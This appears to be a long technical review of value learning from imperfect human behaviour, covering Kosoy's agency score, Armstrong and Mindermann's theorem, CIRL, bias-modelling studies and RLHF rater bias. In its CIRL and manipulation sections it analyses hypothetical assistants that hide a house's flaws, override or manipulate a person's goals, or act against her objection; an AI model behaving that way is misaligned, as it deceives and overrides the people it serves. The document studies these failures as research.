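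She considers the extreme case in which the semidescriptive score g₀ is infinite and the policy is exactly what AIXI would do with some computable utility function. The second condition is an additional assumption because, according to a footnote, an infinite score doesn't seem to guarantee that such a function exists. Even in this case, she doesn't expect the utility function to be completely unique, because small changes to rewards that occur only a limited number of times might not affect the best policy. But the long-run rewards might be unique.

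Her conjecture was that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions are *locally equivalent*. This means that for every infinite history *x*, there is a point in time after which we can write

U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β, with α > 0

for all histories *y* that match *x* up to that point. The numbers α and β can be different for different histories. Within each group of matching histories, the two functions would agree about every gamble.

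In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Frank_R asked whether the condition is too strict, since squaring a utility function between 0 and 1 leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. For example, a certain 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.5. After squaring, the certain option is worth only 0.36, while the gamble is still worth 0.5.

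The second question was whether we could change the utility function far from anything the policy does. In Go, valuing some strange position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture "obviously false" as stated. If the policy never chooses some action, we can define a second utility function that is 0 after that action and the same as the first everywhere else. Because utilities are between 0 and 1, this can only make the rejected action less attractive, so the same policy remains optimal.

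Two utility functions can fit the behaviour of a woman who has never placed a bet and never would equally well. Under one, she would still care about her money, her health and her children if she did bet, while under the other, nothing would matter to her after the first bet. Her behaviour is the same either way, but an assistant handling a bet for her would need to know which one was right.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

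- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions.
- Use what she calls strictly instrumental reward functions.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce. She warns that this might not be enough for an AI that is supposed to pursue the same goals better than the person does.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. She doesn't know how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

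Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* then found a problem with the first repair. Suppose an agent has only two possible observations, labelled here a smoke-free day and a smoking day. Let *k* be the number of smoke-free days before the first smoking day. The two utility functions are 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), and both give 1 to a streak that never ends. In the commenter's example, the agent starts out 75% confident that one action always produces a smoke-free day and the other always produces a smoking day. Taking the first action every time is then optimal for both functions.

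But the functions aren't locally equivalent. Near the endless streak, α would have to be (3/2)^*k*, which is different for every *k*. The difference would also matter to anyone choosing on the agent's behalf. Suppose they had to choose between a guaranteed streak of two days and a gamble with an 80% chance of an endless streak and a 20% chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.8 under both functions. The guaranteed streak is worth 0.75 under the first and about 0.89 under the second, so the gamble is the better choice only under the first.

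The second function is an increasing transformation of the first, so Kosoy's answer did not fully address Frank_R's first question. Transforming a utility function changes expected values, but not always enough to change the best policy. The counterexample is limited, though, because its policy is very simple and so has a small agency score, whereas Kosoy was interested in policies with infinite scores. The commenter suspects that the problem persists for those policies, but says that a concrete example would be hard to find. In a note on the conjecture, Kosoy says only that other versions might be true.

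A proof of a repaired version would be valuable, but it wouldn't help us infer the thrifty woman's goal. The conjecture is about a policy that is exactly optimal for the utility function we want to recover, and hers is optimal for saving money and keeping defaults rather than for thrift. If a uniqueness theorem applied to her, it would imply that this combination was essentially the only goal for which her behaviour was optimal, and we would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

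### The limit of high agency

Kosoy concedes that the inference is presumably accurate only for someone with a very high agency score, who wouldn't need an assistant's help. This also limits her reply to the theorem.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* responds by looking for an advantage that the assistant could have over the person. One possibility is to give it more actions or observations than the person has. Kosoy finds this somewhat disappointing, because an AI should also be able to think better. She prefers to give the assistant faster hardware, or to let it run computations that the person can't run at all.

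These advantages could let the assistant improve on what the person does, but they don't make the inferred goal more accurate. Extra actions could make matters worse by taking the assistant into situations that the person's own choices never lead to. The first counterexample to the uniqueness conjecture shows that behaviour can leave her utility function undetermined in those situations.

A high score also doesn't show that the inference is safe. The agency score is that of whichever utility function does best, so it rises when the method mistakes a bias for a goal. With a uniform policy prior and 1,000 choices, thrift's total is about 253 bits, while the total for the rival, which treats the woman's errors as goals, is about 950. The thrifty woman would therefore look like an almost perfect agent, even though she wastes money on every fifth choice.

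## What the misreading costs, in theory and in experiments

Suppose an assistant concludes that the thrifty woman wants to save money and keep defaults, then takes over her 100 choices. It maximises this rival utility function, so it picks the cheaper option 80 times and leaves the 20 boxes ticked. By her true utility function this scores 80 points, the same as she scored on her own, while an assistant that had inferred thrift would have scored 100. The regret is 20 points, far less than the half-maximal regret in the no-free-lunch result. That result covers the worst possible reward function, whereas the rival function favours the same option as thrift in 80 of the choices.

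The assistant can also leave her worse off than she would be alone. If she keeps only 15 of the 20 defaults, she earns 85 points on her own, and the rival still outscores thrift. The assistant then keeps all 20, so she earns only 80. It does correct her random slips, so if she also bought the expensive option by accident in five of the other 80 choices, she would earn 80 points with or without it.

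The loss is much larger when the ticked boxes are on the choices that matter most. Suppose each of those 20 choices is worth 100 points and each of the other 80 is worth 1. An assistant that maximises the rival gets her 80 of a possible 2,080 points, a loss of 96%.

### When the assistant can change her circumstances

So far the assistant has taken the 20 ticked boxes as given. If it can also choose where she shops, it can affect how many ticked boxes she encounters, and her past choices don't determine what it should do about the boxes.

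Let the rival give 1 point for a cheaper option and *w* points for keeping a default. Her behaviour is perfect under this function for any positive *w*, so the competence score is 100 bits in every case. But the assistant's behaviour depends heavily on *w*:

| Value of keeping a default | Rival's points with 20 ticked boxes | Rival's points with 100 | Rival's points with none | What the assistant prefers |
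|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 200 | 80, plus 20 for the new cheap choices | Shops that tick every box |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | No preference |
| ½ | 90 | 50 | 100 | Shops that tick no boxes |

With *w* = 2, the assistant sends her to shops that tick every box, and she overpays 100 times instead of 20. With *w* = ½, it avoids shops that tick boxes, and she saves money every time, as she wanted, though the assistant has misunderstood why. The version with *w* = 1 is probably a few bits shorter, but this is a weak reason to trust it. Only choices between shops that tick boxes and shops that don't could reveal *w*, and none of her 100 choices was of this kind.

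Even with *w* = 1, an assistant that can add purchases has an incentive to do so, because each extra form adds a point. Subtracting a point from both options on every form would remove this incentive without changing how the function ranks her policies in the original 100 choices.

### Learning from a person who is supposed to be rational

An assistant that affects a person's circumstances also affects what it can learn about her. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats a person and an assistant as partners in a game where only the person knows the reward function. The assistant assumes that she plays perfectly, even if its model of the world predicts that she won't. A little noise or a slight bias in her behaviour does no great harm, but critics soon found other kinds of irrationality that do.

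One example is circular preference. Suppose a woman picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The assistant considers two reward functions equally likely. Both give A 0 points, but one gives B 10 and C 5, and the other gives B 5 and C 10. The assistant loses 1 point if it shows her all three options.

If she were rational, offering only B and C would be worth 10 points under either function, and offering all three would be worth 9. So the assistant offers B and C, she picks B, and it concludes that B is her favourite. If it had offered all three, she would have picked C half the time. If it had offered A and B, she would have picked A, which a rational person would not do under either function. The assistant can be certain of its conclusion because it never offers her the sets of options from which her choices would contradict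 it.

Another example is a person who wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The assistant assumes that she could solve the puzzle if she wanted to, so when she gives up, it infers that she doesn't care. If giving a hint has even a slight downside, the assistant never gives her one.

The most worrying case involves deception. Suppose an assistant builds a house that has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound house is worth 10 to its owner. If the house is flawed, the assistant can either hide the flaws or reveal them, in which case she rejects the house and gets 0. The assistant isn't sure whether she minds being deceived. If she does, approving a house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to her. If she enjoys being deceived, it is worth 11. An assistant that assumes she is perfectly rational expects her to see through the deception and reject the house if she minds, so hiding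 the flaws seems to carry no risk and might gain something. But a real owner doesn't notice the flaws, so she approves the house. If she minds deception, her expected value falls from 8 to −12, and the assistant takes her approval as evidence that she likes being deceived.

Starting out uncertain about the person's goals didn't protect the assistant in any of these cases, because a wrong model of her removed the uncertainty. This limits what we can conclude from a later result by Benavoli and colleagues, who model the interaction as a signalling game in which the person sends information about her preferences and the robot acts on it. They prove that if she is only boundedly rational, the robot must represent its uncertainty about her utility function to remain under her supervision, but they don't prove that doing so is sufficient.

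### Overriding what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulation in an appendix. Their first example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. A person's policy covers every situation, including those in which someone manipulates her, so planner-reward pairs can describe manipulation too.

In their model, the assistant makes one decision. It can leave the person alone, or it can replace her policy with one that perfectly maximises some other reward function of the assistant's choosing. If it replaces her policy, three explanations fit what she does:

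- She is still rational, and in the manipulated state she really does want what she now pursues.
- She is no longer rational, but the manipulation happens to make her do exactly what she wants in that state.
- She wants what she always wanted, and the manipulation makes her act against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides a person's reward function if it leads her into circumstances where her actions have high regret according to that function. This definition can give the wrong answer if the inferred goal is wrong. Sending the thrifty woman to shops with more ticked boxes overrides thrift, because she loses a point at every new box. Under the rival reward function she has no regret, so sending her there counts as harmless.

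The definition also classifies some helpful and neutral behaviour oddly. It has no natural zero point, so an assistant also counts as overriding someone if it could make her perfectly rational and doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

They then show that an assistant may gain from overriding even a fully rational person. Suppose the most she can achieve is 80 points, because the world makes her goals difficult. The assistant could change her so that she pursues something easier, worth 100 points by the new standard and 79.9 by the old one. If it gives the new goal only a 1% chance of being what she truly wants in that state, the change is worth

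0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 79.9 ≈ 80.1

which is slightly more than leaving her alone. The numbers are invented, but the assistant can search through all possible reward functions for one that works.

If she isn't fully rational, the assistant can have a reason to take control of her even without such a gamble. The thrifty woman earns 80 points when left alone and would earn 100 if something turned her into a perfect saver. An assistant that has correctly inferred thrift therefore has more reason to take control than one that has inferred the rival and believes she already chooses perfectly. A correct utility function makes the assistant more useful, but we would still have to add some value for leaving people in charge of their own decisions.

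### Simulated people

The harm from this misreading is hard to measure in real people because an experimenter would have to know what those people truly want. For this reason, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people, whose reward functions they could choose. Their study and the others that follow use noise-based models or pairwise comparisons. None tests a competence score like Kosoy's, so they show what effects a wrong model of human error can have, but not how often her method would go wrong.

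Chan and colleagues began with the *Bellman equation*, which a rational agent can use to value each situation. The value is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what comes next. They altered one part of the equation at a time to model people who choose noisily, overestimate their control over chance, expect good outcomes too often, fear losses, care only about the best moment, or think only a few steps ahead.

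Chan and colleagues' simplest tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and 64 possible reward functions. A program observed up to 30 actions and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It was scored by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. When the program modelled an irrational person as merely noisy, its loss was often much higher than with the correct model. In some cases the loss would have been lower if the program had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting probabilities.

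For example, if the smoker really wants health, an observer who gives health and smoking equal odds has a log loss of 0.69. After seeing her smoke 30 cigarettes, an observer who uses the noise model with α = 2 has a log loss of 60.

With the correct model, however, irrational people's goals were often easier to infer than rational people's. Every bias except the one based on loss aversion made this true in at least one setting. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all of them, so the program's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a random guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

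This won't help with every bias. A short-sighted driver reveals her goals because her mistakes depend on them. The thrifty woman keeps a ticked box whether she cares a little about money or a lot, so an observer with the correct model avoids drawing the wrong conclusion but still learns nothing about her thrift from those 20 choices.

More encouragingly, the model didn't have to be exact. It was often enough to know the type of bias and guess its strength, and a program that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that treated the errors as random noise. But most of these environments were tiny, and all the people were simulated.

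### How wrong can the model be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of the person leads to only a slightly wrong reward function. They measured the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities the model gives to each action with the person's actual probabilities of taking it.

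Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, inference can fail badly even if the assumed model of the person is almost right. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but the squared error in that person's inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

A nearly correct model of a person can infer the wrong preferences if its small error falls on the choice the observer sees. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter sets whether she prefers high or low numbers. She is noisily rational, except that if she has an extreme preference for low numbers, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around one particular number. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only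 about once in a thousand choices, so the model is nearly right about her. But if the observer sees only a choice from that interval, and the number is high, the model infers that she likes high numbers, even though she strongly prefers low ones.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and prove a more useful bound under an extra condition:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence between the person and the model]

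θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the divergence is an average over the situations she actually reaches. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, once raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive.

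The thrifty woman doesn't meet this condition, because she keeps a default with probability 1 whatever she values, and a constant probability has no curvature. The theorem also assumes that her behaviour and the correct model of her errors identify a unique reward function, so it doesn't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

Where the bound does apply, it can be very loose. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

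2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the discount factor in the model and γ* is the person's own. With two actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the limit is 360, which is too large to rule anything out.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are therefore more informative than their theoretical bound. In three small grid environments and a game called Lunar Lander, simulated people had false beliefs about how the world worked or, in the grids, were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model of the person, without sudden jumps. Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten real people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed good play would presumably place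 their intended landing spot too close to the start, and so treat the crash as intended. As the model became more like the imitation program, the error in the inferred landing spot shrank.

The two studies are compatible because small errors in a model may do little harm, while treating a strong, regular bias as noise is a large error. The evidence from the ten players is weaker than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues combined them into a single imitated policy. Averaging can hide the regular mistakes of individual players, as it does with default effects.

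### Adjusting the level of noise

We could treat an unreliable person as noisier instead of describing each bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with a calibration stage. They gave a simulated person a known reward function, estimated the noise level from what she did, and then used that level to infer an unknown reward function.

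Calibrating the noise level reduced the regret for short-sighted people and for those who care only about the best moment, compared with a fixed default level. It didn't help with optimists, because their estimated noise level varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a level measured on one task wasn't much use on the next. Even where calibration helped, the results were often much worse than those of a program that was given the actual bias.

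Ghosal and colleagues also found that it is safer to underestimate someone's rationality than to overestimate it. The probability that the model gives to a suboptimal choice under the person's true reward function falls exponentially as her assumed rationality rises. For the smoker, lowering α from 2 to 0.1 cuts the odds against health after 30 cigarettes to about 20 to 1, so the observer is less confident but still wrong.

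In a study with seven real users, calibration improved what the program learned from demonstrations, which users gave with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference to what the program learned from comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. Calibration depends on people being able to pursue an assigned goal, but a person who can follow instructions to save money in an experiment might still leave boxes ticked at home.

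Studies with seven or ten people are small, but many papers in this field have no outside participants. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tried on people other than the researchers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on imperfect people generally assumes their policy stays the same, although someone practising a new task may be making different mistakes by the end.

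### What language models learn from raters

Developers of language models also infer a reward function from imperfect choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. If raters regularly make the same mistake, the reward model can learn it as part of what they want.

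*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which an evaluator misses a security vulnerability in some code, so her ratings fit a reward function that gives points for vulnerabilities. Only someone who knows what the evaluator believed about the code can recover the correct function, and even then not always. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't necessarily expose such a mistake, because they may all share the same bias, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out.

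Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how a model responds to systematic errors of this kind. For each of a set of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, such as anchoring, they paired a correct answer with a biased one. Three labels per question preferred the biased answer and one preferred the correct one. Before training on these labels, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger of their two datasets. Afterwards, it did so about 1.7% of the time, although a quarter of the labels had been right.

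Horter and colleagues fixed the raters' assumed rationality at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, and the choice made almost no difference. This follows from the standard model of comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward multiplied by the rationality level β. If raters prefer the biased answer 3 to 1, its reward must be higher by ln 3/β to fit their choices, which is about 1.1 when β = 1 and about 11 when β = 0.1. A lower β therefore makes the difference larger but doesn't change its direction. Training the language model to seek high reward then makes it give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

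Horter and colleagues got much better results by giving each label its own β. Another language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and labels that looked biased counted for less. The trained model then answered correctly 67.6% of the time. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label counts for more than three times as much as each biased label, so the model that estimates bias has to be fairly accurate. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point.

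This result shows that reward models can learn systematic errors, but not how often real raters make them, because Horter and colleagues constructed the labels. The repair also requires a judge that can already identify which answers are mistakes.

There is some evidence that real raters tend to prefer text to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues found this *typicality bias* in 2025, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). A reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will preserve the bias, and collecting more ratings won't remove it.

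Researchers connect this bias with *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps giving similar answers to the same request. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to the stage where models learn from preferences. After that training, models gave answers that all meant the same thing for between 40 and 79% of the questions in one benchmark. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the data, answers can instead be too varied, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the intended level in both cases.

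It is also unclear how much of this preference is a mistake. A rater who picks a familiar joke may enjoy it more, or may be in a hurry and choose whatever is easiest to read. One workaround, *Verbalized Sampling*, doesn't depend on the answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a user asks the model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This can bring back less typical jokes without changing the reward learned from raters.

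## Assuming or learning the form of the error

A program infers goals much better when it has a roughly correct model of the person's errors, but someone has to supply that model. Researchers have specified the model by hand, treated errors as the result of false beliefs, and trained neural networks to learn the model. We can test each approach on the thrifty woman's 100 choices, including the 20 boxes she left ticked. A good method should rank the explanation that she values only thrift above the explanation that she also values keeping defaults.

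### Writing the biases down

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five unknowns: her utility function, her beliefs about the world, what type of planner she is, how steeply she discounts the future, and how noisy her choices are. Discounting multiplies the utility of anything *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), so a larger *k* means more impatience. A *Naive* planner expects to weigh her options later as she weighs them now, so she can give in to temptations she did not foresee. A *Sophisticated* planner predicts her own impatience and plans around it. Given a sequence of actions, their program uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of the five unknowns.

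A person's route on a single walk can reveal temptation. Suppose Alice starts along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns off on the way and eats at a donut shop. An identical donut shop was closer to her starting point, so if she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone there.

Some invented numbers show how discounting produces this walk. Suppose a donut gives Alice a utility of 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, the café gives her 2 and then 6, and *k* is 1. At the start, the nearer donut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 6. The donut's discounted value is 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café's is 2/7 + 6/8, or about 1.04, so Alice heads for the café. When she is one step from the second donut shop and three from the café, the donut's value is about 2.3 and the café's is only 1.7, so she goes to the donut shop instead.

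This happens only if the café's later benefit is between about 5 and 9. With a smaller benefit she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and with a larger one she would have walked past the second. The walk is therefore quite informative about her preferences, as long as the program's model includes hyperbolic discounting. If it doesn't, and Alice knows where both shops are, the program can explain the walk only by treating her choices as very noisy.

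Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated four explanations of a new walk. The highest-rated explanation was that the walker had given in to temptation or, when the walk included a long detour around the donut shop, had avoided it. In the second, 71 people who did not know the walker's preferences or beliefs wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

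In the third experiment, 50 people saw the diner who ate donuts in two episodes out of three, and 54% inferred that he preferred the café. The program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. The figures are close, but 54% of a group reaching a conclusion isn't the same as one observer being 54% sure of it. The paper gives the human figure a margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split, and with 50 judges the margin should probably be about twice as wide. The judges evidently didn't assume that he preferred whatever he chose most often, but they were divided on whether he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

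Discounting accounts for some of the thrifty woman's mistakes. Suppose unticking a box takes effort worth 1 today and saves 20 when the bill arrives in 30 days. With *k* = 1 per day, the saving is worth 20/31, or about 0.65, so she leaves the box ticked. But discounting can't explain why she leaves a box ticked when she pays on the spot, because the saving is then worth the full 20.

We could add a bias towards defaults to the list without knowing how strong it is. The planner would keep each default with some fixed probability, and we would treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. The chance that a thrifty person with this planner keeps all 20 defaults is then 1/21. The rival, which predicts every kept box with certainty, gains only log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, and loses 20 bits for its extra rule, so the thrifty explanation is still ahead by almost 16 bits. The rival's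 gain grows slowly with more data. It is still under 8 bits after 200 kept defaults, and would take about a million to reach 20.

This is a big improvement on the competence score, but the calculation counts the bits needed to write the rule about defaults into the rival and not those needed to write it into the planner. If we add 20 bits for the planner's rule as well, thrift ends up 4.4 bits behind. The modeller decided that the rule belongs in the planner by putting it on the list of biases.

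Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer instead that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the unfinished paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

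Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices usually don't allow for errors. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the shocks that make choices look random are parts of a person's reward that the researcher can't see. These hidden rewards vary from one choice to the next, so they can't easily explain why someone keeps the default 20 times in a row. The researcher has to put that regular behaviour into the reward function, which leads to the rival explanation that the person wants to keep the default.

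This matters when economists use the inferred preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car owners which found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. If buyers regularly misjudged what a car would cost to run, a model like the one in that study would treat the misjudgement as part of their taste in cars.

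### Mistakes as false beliefs

A person can also choose badly because she has false beliefs about the world. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, the walker may take the long detour to reach a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed, rather than to avoid donuts.

The thrifty woman may likewise keep the ticked boxes because she thinks they are safer. Suppose travel insurance costs 20 and a trip that goes wrong costs 500 without it. If 1% of trips go wrong, she loses 5 on average without insurance, so she should untick the box. But if she believes 10% of trips go wrong, she expects to lose 50 without insurance, so keeping the box ticked is consistent with being thrifty.

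So if we let the environment prior vary, her 100 choices have at least three explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | What she believes | How she chooses | An assistant that knows the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | To save money | The true odds | Keeps any default | Unticks the box |
| Goal | To save money and keep defaults | The true odds | Takes the best option | Leaves it ticked |
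| False belief | To save money | Defaults prevent expensive trouble | Takes the best option | Unticks the box |

According to her supposed beliefs, all 100 of her choices save money, so with a uniform policy prior the false-belief explanation gets the full 100 bits of competence. If the belief takes 20 bits to describe, the explanation ties with its rival, so this time the true utility function has a chance. The explanation is still wrong if she keeps boxes out of habit, but an assistant that accepted it would do the right thing.

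### Trading probability against utility

Unfortunately, choices that result from a false belief can always be explained instead by an accurate belief and an unusual utility function. The woman who cares only about money and thinks that 10% of trips go wrong makes the same choices as a woman who knows the figure is 1% but cares more about money when she is in trouble. For the second woman, each unit of money counts 10 times as much if the trip goes wrong, and 10/11 as much if it goes well.

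| | Chance of trouble | Weight on money in trouble | Weight on money otherwise | Value of buying insurance | Value of going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 10% | 1 | 1 | −20 | −50 |
| Unusual values | 1% | 10 | 10/11 | −20 | −50 |

For the second woman, insurance is worth 0.01 × (−200) + 0.99 × (−18.18) = −20, and going without it is worth 0.01 × (−5,000) = −50. Both values equal the first woman's. The same holds for every other decision about the trip, because expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by weight, and these products are 0.1 and 0.9 for both women.

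But they need different help. An assistant that knows the true odds should untick the box for the first woman, who would then lose 5 on average instead of 20, and leave it ticked for the second.

Abram Demski makes the general point in *Policy Alignment*, a post about what an assistant should learn from a person, and shows that it applies even to a perfectly rational agent. He credits the point to Vladimir Nesov and, before him, to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. His example is an agent that maximises love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. We could explain this by saying either that the agent considers a loveless world almost impossible or that it doesn't care what happens in one.

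New information may help tell the two explanations apart. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* starts from a founder who would rather think of her company as having a 90% chance of making $1 billion than a 10% chance of making $9 billion, though both are worth $900 million on average. The post objects that a distorted probability affects her other beliefs and that she can no longer use evidence in the same way. The woman who thinks that 10% of trips go wrong should also expect more of her friends' trips to go wrong, and she should cancel her insurance after reading enough claims statistics. Reading them would change nothing for the woman with unusual values, because she already knows them.

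Evidence can therefore separate these two simple explanations. It can't exclude a more contrived utility function, under which money matters more to her in worlds where trips often go wrong. With that function, she would lose interest in insurance as she learned that trips don't often go wrong, just as a woman correcting a false belief would. A penalty on complexity helps, since such a function probably takes more bits to describe than the false belief.

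In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski describes a stranger exchange between probabilities and utilities. He draws each event as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its utility on the vertical axis, so steeper arrows represent better events. Rotating the whole diagram changes every probability and utility but, within limits, keeps the slopes in the same order, so the preferences stay the same.

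In his example, a traveller must go left or right and may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, going left is worth 1 and going right −1. In Right World, going right is worth 0.5 and going left −0.5. Going left is better because it is worth 0.25 on average, while going right is worth −0.25. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the averages are about 0.97 and 0.29, so going left is still better. But the traveller now apparently believes that going left makes Left World 25% likely, while going right makes it 69% likely.

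A commenter points out that we could require the traveller's beliefs about the world not to depend on which path he takes. This seems reasonable, and it excludes the rotation. It doesn't exclude the exchange in the insurance example, where neither woman thinks buying insurance affects the trip. To exclude the exchange, we would have to assume that money matters equally whether or not the trip goes wrong, which is an assumption about what the women value.

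This problem arises in ADAM because it searches over utility functions U and machines M together, and M determines the person's beliefs. For example, trouble becomes ten times as likely under a machine on which the programs for troubled worlds are about 3.3 bits shorter. When two pairs (U, M) give every policy the same expected utility, the same policies do at least as well as the observed one under both pairs. The pairs therefore score equally on competence, and only the penalty K(U, M) can separate them. If the false belief and the unusual values take about the same number of bits to describe, the programming language determines which one ADAM outputs.

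If the prior can vary, the split between beliefs and goals is undetermined. The simpler version of the measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this by fixing the prior in advance. But it then cannot represent a false belief, so the woman who overestimates the danger looks like someone who values insurance for its own sake.

Demski would rather not separate beliefs from utilities at all. In *policy alignment*, the assistant takes the action that the person would prefer, given both her beliefs and her utilities. Only the product of the two matters, so the assistant can't go wrong by splitting it incorrectly. This resembles Kosoy's suggestion of recovering a kind of product when the prior is unknown. But the assistant would then leave the box ticked for both women, including the one who is wasting money because she has the odds wrong.

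Demski replies that the person's beliefs include how she would respond to evidence. If she trusts an insurer's statistics more than her own guess, the assistant can use them on her behalf. A commenter counters that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if the person would object. Demski answers that the person would want it to buy the ticket if she thought it was reliable about lotteries, and otherwise she has good reason to refuse.

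His proposal also starts by setting irrationality aside. If the thrifty woman leaves boxes ticked out of habit, her beliefs and utilities both favour unticking them, but someone still has to work out that the habit isn't part of either. He acknowledges that the assistant would need to identify what is irrational in her beliefs, much as value learning must for her goals.

### Learning the planner

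Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases by training a neural network to model the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because we can calculate how a small change in the reward affects the policy, we can infer the reward by adjusting it until the network reproduces what the person did.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies if the network can represent any planner, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which they admit is strong, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately. One method assumes that the researchers know the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. The other method assumes that the person is close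 to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six simulated people were an optimal planner, a Naive discounter, a Sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated how reliably their moves would work, and one who underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version. The methods received 8,000 policies from each person, and the known-reward method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an optimal agent collects when it pursues the inferred reward.

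| Planner used to infer the reward | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
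| Network trained on everything from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

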